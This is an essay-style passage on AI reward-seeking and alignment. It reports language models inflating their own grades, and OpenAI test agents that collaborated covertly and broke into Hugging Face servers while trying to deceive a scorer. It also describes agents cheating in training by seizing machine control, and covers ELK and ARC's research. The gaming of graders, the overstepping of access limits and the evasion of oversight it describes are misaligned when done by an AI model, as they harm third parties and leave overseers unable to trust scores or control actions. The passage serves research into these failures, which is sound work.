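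The summaries may have suffered because REINFORCE learns from r − b, the grade minus the recent average. Once nearly every grade is 1, the average is close to 1 too, so r − b is almost zero for good and bad summaries alike, and the algorithm has little to learn from. But the other model, Mistral-7B, still scored about 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can cheat and keep doing the task.

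These models need not have wanted reward or even had a concept of it. Writing a high number earned reward, so the algorithm made high numbers more likely. Africa and Ting did not test whether the models would have looked for another way to raise the reward if the grade were removed. They caution that larger models might resist inflating their grades, or might inflate them more subtly.

Researchers can also produce this behaviour deliberately. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that stand in for human ratings, and to hide that it was doing so. A network can therefore learn to pursue what a reward model favours, although in this case its trainers intended it to.

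### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents pursuing a test score broke into another company's computers. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

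Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

The agents could already work out the hidden data for any task, so they didn't need to steal the answers. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would check their records and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, and some hoped that private data at Hugging Face would show how it worked.

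OpenAI's scorer never read the records, although the agents feared it would, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they had. ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the extra work did not improve their score. Predicting what the agents would do would have required knowing their mistaken beliefs as well as their goal.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model could assign several motives to each agent.

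| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 per cent of them, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30 per cent it was to find solutions or earlier records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

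OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* instead describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions. Cotra (2026) says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she too had expected to find a theft of answer keys before she joined the investigation. The classifications alone would not settle which account is right, but agents that could already produce every answer had little reason to steal answers, which favours the investigators' account.

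Each run ended when the agent submitted its answer, so the agent would never see its score. A goal of receiving a high score as an input therefore does not explain the attack well. If these agents had a goal about the score, it concerned whether OpenAI's system would record a pass, which is a fact outside the agents.

In this test, the record that mattered was on somebody else's computer. The agents tried to influence it, and while looking for a way to do so, they got onto the servers of a company with no part in the test. They didn't need a lasting reward signal to protect, or any wish to survive the test, to do this. Dmytry had expected that a system engineers can build would meet its goal by changing its own record and would have no need to disturb anyone else.

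Some of the agents' behaviour does not look like the pursuit of their own scores. Several risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. Some of them thought they had little to lose because they had already spoiled their chances. One judged its "own utility maybe already near zero" and concluded that the sacrifice was rational. But it still had a very large budget left, and helping the others could not improve its own result. Agents also shared discoveries freely when they had nothing to gain.

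### Where the behaviour came from

OpenAI's explanation begins with training, in which its models learned to work together through an official collaboration tool and, in rare cases, through improvised channels as well. This fits Turner's view, since cooperation had accompanied reward and the agents kept cooperating when it did not improve their own scores.

Cheating had also earned reward during training. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a positive reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp but had no proper way to set the time, so it gave itself full control of the machine and changed it. OpenAI reviewed the models' training and found that this sort of cheating and unauthorized probing had become more common as training went on.

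Impossible tasks brought out these habits. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22 per cent), but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them work for longer.

The scoring gave OpenAI's agents no reason to give up on a task they could not solve. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, describes an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors. An agent that could not solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this probably contributed to the reported attack on Hugging Face.

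A little arithmetic shows the effect on an agent that cares about its score. Let a pass be worth 1 and a fail 0, and let p be the chance that cheating works. Giving up is worth 0 and cheating is worth p, so even a tiny chance makes it worth trying. If getting caught instead cost c points, cheating would be worth

p − (1 − p) × c

Giving up becomes the better choice once the penalty exceeds about 0.05 if p is 5 per cent, or 1 if p is 50 per cent. A small penalty can therefore discourage cheating that is unlikely to work, but not cheating that usually works.

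Financiarul also describes a separate Anthropic experiment on tasks with known loopholes. After being repeatedly rewarded for using them, the model became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one cybersecurity exercise, it reportedly attacked systems outside its assignment to get the correct answers. This goes beyond the 2024 experiment because rewarding shortcuts led the model to act against other systems, not only against its own reward function.

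### Three reasons to pursue a score

None of this establishes what the agents ultimately wanted, because the same attack on the server could have different causes. An agent might pursue a score for its own sake. It might want the score as a means to something else, such as getting developers to keep using it. Or it might have no goal about the score and just repeat the kinds of behaviour that training reinforced.

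A reader of Cotra's account suggested that the system was instead just trying very hard to complete its task and found that concealment and influencing the evaluator helped. This explanation is harder to reconcile with the many agents that were confident their task was impossible but kept looking for a way to get credit for it.

The agents' written reasoning helps but doesn't settle the question. When a model writes about getting a high reward, the phrase may only mean doing well, or the model may be imitating text about AI from its training data. A belief about the grader can also affect what the model does without appearing in its written reasoning.

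A better test would be to change what the model believes and see whether its behaviour changes too. The table shows what to expect if the model accepts the new belief and nothing else changes.

| New belief | Wants the score for its own sake | Wants the score as a means | Acts from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader now rewards a different kind of answer | Gives the new kind | Gives the new kind | Gives the old kind |
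| Nobody will use the scores for anything | Still seeks a high score | Stops seeking it | Carries on as before |

Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have developed a test of the first sort, described in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026). The paper starts from the problem that a model can give the right outputs for the wrong reasons. For example, one game-playing agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin.

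Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a method that trains a model further on invented documents to change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Those beliefs then conflict with what users or developers want, and the method measures how often the model follows each. For example, one copy of a model might learn that the grader rewards long answers and another that it rewards short ones, while the user asks both for a medium-length answer. If their answers differ in length, their beliefs about the grader must be affecting what they do.

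This can distinguish a model that follows the grader from one that acts from habit, but it can't show whether a model pursues the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. Testing that would require the model to believe that nobody will use the scores, and a capable model that is told this may suspect that it is part of a test.

OpenAI's follow-up work is ambiguous for similar reasons. In preliminary experiments, the models became more than 100 times less likely to break into out-of-scope systems when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses in its products. Those instructions may resemble situations in which training reinforced restraint. But an agent that wanted a high score might also behave better, because it could infer from the instructions that the grader would punish a break-in. That agent could resume breaking in if it became confident that the grader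 would not notice.

The range of possible motives is also wider than the table shows. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward in the current episode, meaning its current task, and argues that several similar motives are at least comparably plausible and carry different risks. For example, an AI that wants developers to keep deploying it has to consider more than its current task, and might accept a low score on that task if doing so made deployment more likely.

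## Whether caring about the outside world makes a safe goal easier to give

If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a goal about OpenAI's records, training had already produced a goal about the outside world. According to the second half of RedFishBlueFish's dilemma, this should be partly good news, because an AI that can care about real paperclips can presumably care about real people too.

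There is a good case for this. An AI with a goal about the world could count deaths as well as paperclips, and the variable it needs is probably in its world model already, since it could hardly predict human affairs without keeping track of who is alive. Designers could then give the workshop machine the utility

U = paperclips made − 1,000,000,000 × people killed

The machine would reject a plan that made a million extra paperclips and killed one person, because the plan would score 999 million points less than doing nothing. It would also refuse to let anyone delete the second term, because it would judge the deletion by its present utility function, and so it would protect a safe goal as firmly as a dangerous one.

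### What language models know about values

People want an AI to do more than avoid killing them, and for a long time nobody knew how to put their other wishes into a form a machine could use. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argues in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models have made this much easier. He gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, which usually answers sensibly when someone describes an outcome and asks whether it is good.

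Barnett thinks GPT-4 does more than understand human values, because it also rates outcomes openly. An AI that understood human values but lied about them or said nothing couldn't be used this way. He expected GPT-4's successors to judge outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person does. Their answers would then serve as an explicit "human value function", which designers could in principle connect to a program that maximizes it, without having to define coffee in terms of atoms.

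Barnett directed the argument at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of the Singularity Institute, whose writers had often illustrated the danger with wishes that go wrong. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a building but forgets to specify that she should be unhurt. Soares gave a talk in 2017 about the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. GPT-4 would be unlikely to misread either request. Barnett concluded that a usable value function is easier to specify than MIRI had suggested. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about that function, and he agreed that MIRI had never expected AIs to lack an understanding of human values.

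A commenter on the post pointed out that "human values" can mean what people say when asked, or what they would conclude after far more reflection than anyone has time for. GPT-4 is good evidence only about the first, but the first may be enough for keeping people alive. In a passage Barnett quotes, Yudkowsky says he isn't asking for perfect agreement with human values, and that even getting a powerful AI not to kill everyone is too much to expect of present techniques.

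### Knowing a value and acting on it

All three versions of the workshop machine had the information that a photograph adds nothing to the tray, but only one used it in choosing what to do. An AI could likewise predict exactly which outcomes people would call terrible and give those predictions no weight in its choices. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda uses contraception as an example, since people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but don't conclude that contraceptives are wrong.

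One commenter on Barnett's argument explained why training might give an AI the knowledge but not the motive. If an AI has false beliefs about chemistry, its predictions fail and training corrects them, but a bad goal need not make its predictions worse. Another replied that trainers can supply the missing correction by rewarding good conduct as regularly as accurate prediction. This works for conduct that they can see and judge. But suppose an AI wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and expects to get more computing time later if it behaves well now. It would earn the same rewards as an AI that valued good conduct for its own sake, so trainers could not tell the two apart from the rewards alone.

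In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might be faking its good behaviour, or might predict human morality without caring about it. He finds both less plausible than the simple explanation that alignment generalizes well, as many other properties of trained models do. He adds that judging an answer is usually easier than producing one, which should help people supervise systems smarter than themselves.

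This was a reasonable interpretation of GPT-4, but later systems are harder to interpret. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center (ARC), writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent and are fully aware that developers are evaluating them. He thinks they focus on their immediate task and would try to take over only if this helped them complete it. An AI with an ambitious goal about the world would worry him much more, yet it might look better behaved. If it wanted to be deployed as widely as possible, it would do whatever made it look aligned in every test. A system that drifted towards such a goal during training would score well, and training would reinforce the drift.

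RedFishBlueFish's inference therefore depends on how the AI came to care about the world. If designers deliberately gave it a goal about paperclips, they could probably give it a different one, but a goal that appeared by accident isn't evidence that they can choose what the AI wants.

### Some variable or the right one

A second reply to RedFishBlueFish is that a safe goal is harder to specify than a dangerous one. An AI can be dangerous if its utility depends on almost any quantity in the outside world that it could increase with more resources, such as paperclips, stamps or copies of itself. To be safe, it needs a goal that covers what people care about. Even the penalty for killing people is not quite right. With the penalty as it stands, the machine could let people starve. If designers changed it to count every death, the machine might lock everyone in padded rooms to prevent accidents.

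Wrong goals outnumber right ones, but this doesn't prove that training will usually produce a wrong one. Calculators get sums right even though every sum has countless wrong answers. The danger depends on what training produces when it fails to produce the right goal. Dmytry expected most failures to end in wireheading, in which case wrong goals about the world might be rare.

Suppose a method produces 100 systems, and 90 of them tamper with their own inputs or records and do no useful work. Developers notice, discard those systems and keep training until they get one that does its job. The invented numbers below show what they would end up with.

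| | Wireheads | Wrong goal about the world | Right goal about the world | Chance that the first system they keep has a wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other misses are common | 90 | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Nearly all misses are wireheading | 90 | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The 90 wireheads take up time but don't affect the last column, which depends only on the ratio of wrong goals to right ones among the remaining systems. The second reply holds even if most failures end in wireheading, as long as most of the other systems have wrong goals too. It fails if wireheading is almost the only way to go wrong. Nobody has measured these proportions. The table also assumes that developers recognize every wirehead, but a capable reward-seeker might keep working until it could tamper safely.

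RedFishBlueFish could also answer that more motivations would be safe than the second reply assumes. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of the safety would come from an AI's motivation to reject options for rogue behaviour, and that the AI need not want the same long-term outcomes as people. Such an AI would refuse to disable its off switch even if it calculated that doing so would produce more paperclips or save lives. Its motives wouldn't have to resemble human ones, as long as it behaved safely in every dangerous situation it actually met. This looks easier than conveying everything people value, and it avoids the padded rooms, because the AI wouldn't break its rule against rogue behaviour for any outcome. The AI would still have to apply that rule correctly to plans that no person has thought of.

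### Searching for the model's mistakes

If someone connected Barnett's value function to a powerful planner, it would need to do more than answer ordinary moral questions well. The most serious objection in the discussion of his post was that answering such questions as well as a person does is different from identifying outcomes that remain good when a powerful machine pursues them.

To see how force can matter, suppose a model rates nearly all plans correctly on a scale from 0 to 10, but one plan in a million is a disaster that it mistakenly rates at 100. A planner draws plans at random and carries out the one with the highest rating.

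| Plans considered | Chance of choosing a disaster |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The rating model is equally accurate in every row. Someone who tested it on 1,000 random plans would probably find nothing wrong, but the wider search would still find its mistake. The result depends on the mistake being large. If the model never misrated a plan by more than one point, the chosen plan would be at most two points worse than the best available, however many plans the planner considered.

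Beren Millidge argues in a post written at the AI safety company Conjecture that capable agents will have to rely on models like this one. A designer who wrote a fixed utility function for paperclips would have to choose its input. If the function took observations, the machine would lose utility whenever it looked away from its paperclips, even to make more, and a new camera could break the function. If it took the machine's estimate of the state of the world, the designer would need to know in advance how a future superintelligence would represent that state. Millidge admits he can't prove this impossible, but he expects agents to learn the function from rated examples instead, just as they learn everything else.

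He thinks people could correct a learned function after deployment by supplying better examples. He also expects it to generalize about as well as the agent's other abilities, since the same kind of network would learn both. If so, there is less reason to fear that an AI's competence will carry over to new situations while its values do not. But the function can also drift as the agent learns, or learn the wrong thing from its examples.

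A further problem is that the planner optimizes against the reward model. Millidge says that a planner will often steer towards strange situations where the model wrongly predicts a high reward, since this can be easier than doing the task. He calls this a subtler form of wireheading. The agent can do it without altering its sensors or code, by finding a real state of the world that its learned values overrate.

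Millidge is fairly hopeful because he expects the resulting plans to overfit the noise in the model and produce incoherent actions, so an agent can't usefully optimize harder than the accuracy of its values allows. This is plausible if the errors are scattered and change with each round of learning, since an agent could hardly spend years on a project it kept re-rating. It is less convincing if an error persists, because the error is in the ratings, and the world model that works out how to reach the misrated state may be excellent.

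As a safeguard, he proposes an agent that tracks how uncertain its ratings are, or one that uses quantilization, which means choosing at random among fairly good plans. If the planner in the example picked a random plan from the top 1 per cent, the chance of a disaster would be 1 in 10,000, no matter how many plans it considered. That is much safer for one decision, but over 10,000 independent decisions the chance of at least one disaster would be back to 63 per cent. Quantilization also requires that most of the plans it draws from be harmless.

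### Pointing to the sandwich

Some researchers have tried to attach a chosen goal to the world directly. Arbital states the difficulty as one of pointing an AI at a particular hidden cause of what it senses, and a research agenda from 2016 sketched a way to do this. Suppose people want a machine to put a sandwich in a room that has a camera, a scale and a person with a reward button. They first put a real sandwich there while the machine watches, and they record the state of its world model, G. The machine then compresses each state s into a short list of numbers, φ(s), chosen to be useful for predicting what it would observe after various actions. Its utility is higher the closer a state comes to G:

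U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖²

The expression on the right is the squared distance between the two lists, with a minus sign.

This handles an ordinary trick in which the machine prints a picture of a sandwich for the camera, puts a rock of the right weight on the scale and fools the person into pressing the button. Every reading would match a real sandwich for the moment, but moving the camera would show that the picture was paper. The real sandwich and the fake lead to different predictions, so φ should place them far apart. Hibbard's light and its picture differed in the same way.

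The method fails if the machine can plug its sensors into a delusion box that simulates a sandwich convincingly no matter what the machine does next. All its later observations would match what it would observe in a room with a real sandwich, so φ could give both states the same numbers, and the machine would then value them equally. A more capable machine could build such a box more easily.

The 2016 agenda suggested also looking at the past. Just before the machine is fully inside the simulation, it could still leave and find the room empty, so φ places that moment far from G. If designers require φ to change slowly, it can't jump to G one step later. For example, if the earlier state is 10 units from G and φ can move only 1 unit per step, the simulated state must be at least 9 units away. But the limit doesn't guarantee that distance if the machine enters the simulation in ten stages,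 making the way out a little harder each time. The agenda left the idea for others to formalize and test.

Arbital describes another approach, in which an agent is supposed to put an apricot on a plate. Trainers repeatedly give the agent new powers, each of which gives it an easier way to earn reward without supplying the apricot. At first, the agent gets an extra signal when it earns a reward by faking. Then the trainers turn the signal off, extend the agent's powers again and see whether it still supplies apricots. It must also get better at supplying them as its powers grow, because otherwise a designer could pass the test by switching off its learning.

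### The vault with cameras that can lie

ARC's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) takes up a closely related problem in a form that suits neural networks. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault by operating many devices. The AI's predictor takes a camera's footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions predicted to produce a video that looks good.

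Many of the possible plans are too complicated for a person to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. To predict the resulting video correctly, the predictor must account for the picture, so it must contain the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to extract that information. Barnett's proposal has the same problem, because a value function that scores outcomes from their descriptions can't penalize a theft that the description leaves out.

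Most people would first try adding a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Trainers would teach it with easy cases, where they know what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The following comparison of the two uses invented numbers.

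| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Matches 1,000 training labels, all correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Matches 1,000 training labels, 10 of them mistaken | 990 | 1,000 |
| Its answer when a picture that no person could detect has replaced the diamond | The diamond has gone | The diamond is there |

Training on perfect labels doesn't favour either one, but a few human errors in the labels make it favour the wrong one, the human simulator. An AI that relied on the human simulator would again do best by fooling people.

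Christiano and colleagues then proposed better training methods and looked for a case that would defeat each of them:

- A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people and then supply the correct labels. But a reporter that simulated an extremely thorough human observer would pass this training, and it would still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows.
- AI assistants could teach people the physics. But training a network may uncover facts far more cheaply than assistants can explain them, so people would fall behind.
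- A program could search for the most accurate picture of the world that people could adopt, and people could answer questions with that. But the most accurate picture might have no entry for diamonds, which brings back the problem of ontology identification.

These cases show only that the methods could fail. ARC was looking for a method that works in the worst case, and the argument alone doesn't establish which reporter ordinary training would produce. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that the easiest way for a reporter to answer questions would be to translate information the predictor already contains. They also argued that a solution could do more than protect diamonds, since truthful answers to even simple questions might be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful AI.

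### ARC's work in 2026

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be well on the way to solving the problem or understand clearly why it was so difficult. By 2024, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the report and had turned to explaining how networks produce their outputs, according to its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, also from ARC, uses the vault example again to discuss how to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that someone will tamper with the cameras. Both predictions produce the same video, but the computation behind them should differ.

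ARC plans to find explanations of why a network behaves as it does in training, use them to predict how it will behave in new situations, and then use those predictions to train it better. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano illustrates how far away this is by noting that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem by running it many times, but nobody can calculate the rate by analysing the network. According to a copy of its home page on Longterm Wiki, ARC is currently trying to do better than random sampling at understanding what networks output.

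Christiano also believes that such explanations would help designers define a training objective in terms of what causes a network's observations. An AI could then learn to produce images of a diamond that are caused by a real diamond. This is close to the goal set out in Arbital and the 2016 agenda, but he says ARC has spent little time on it recently because finding explanations at all will probably be the main obstacle.

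The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but gives the second less than even odds. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* criticizes the plan on this point. A commenter replied that people could once have raised similar doubts about training itself, since no network has room to store separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, yet training finds the general rule. That is a reason to try, but networks learn general rules from huge amounts of data, and nobody has a comparable supply of correct explanations.

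Christiano thinks ARC has about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
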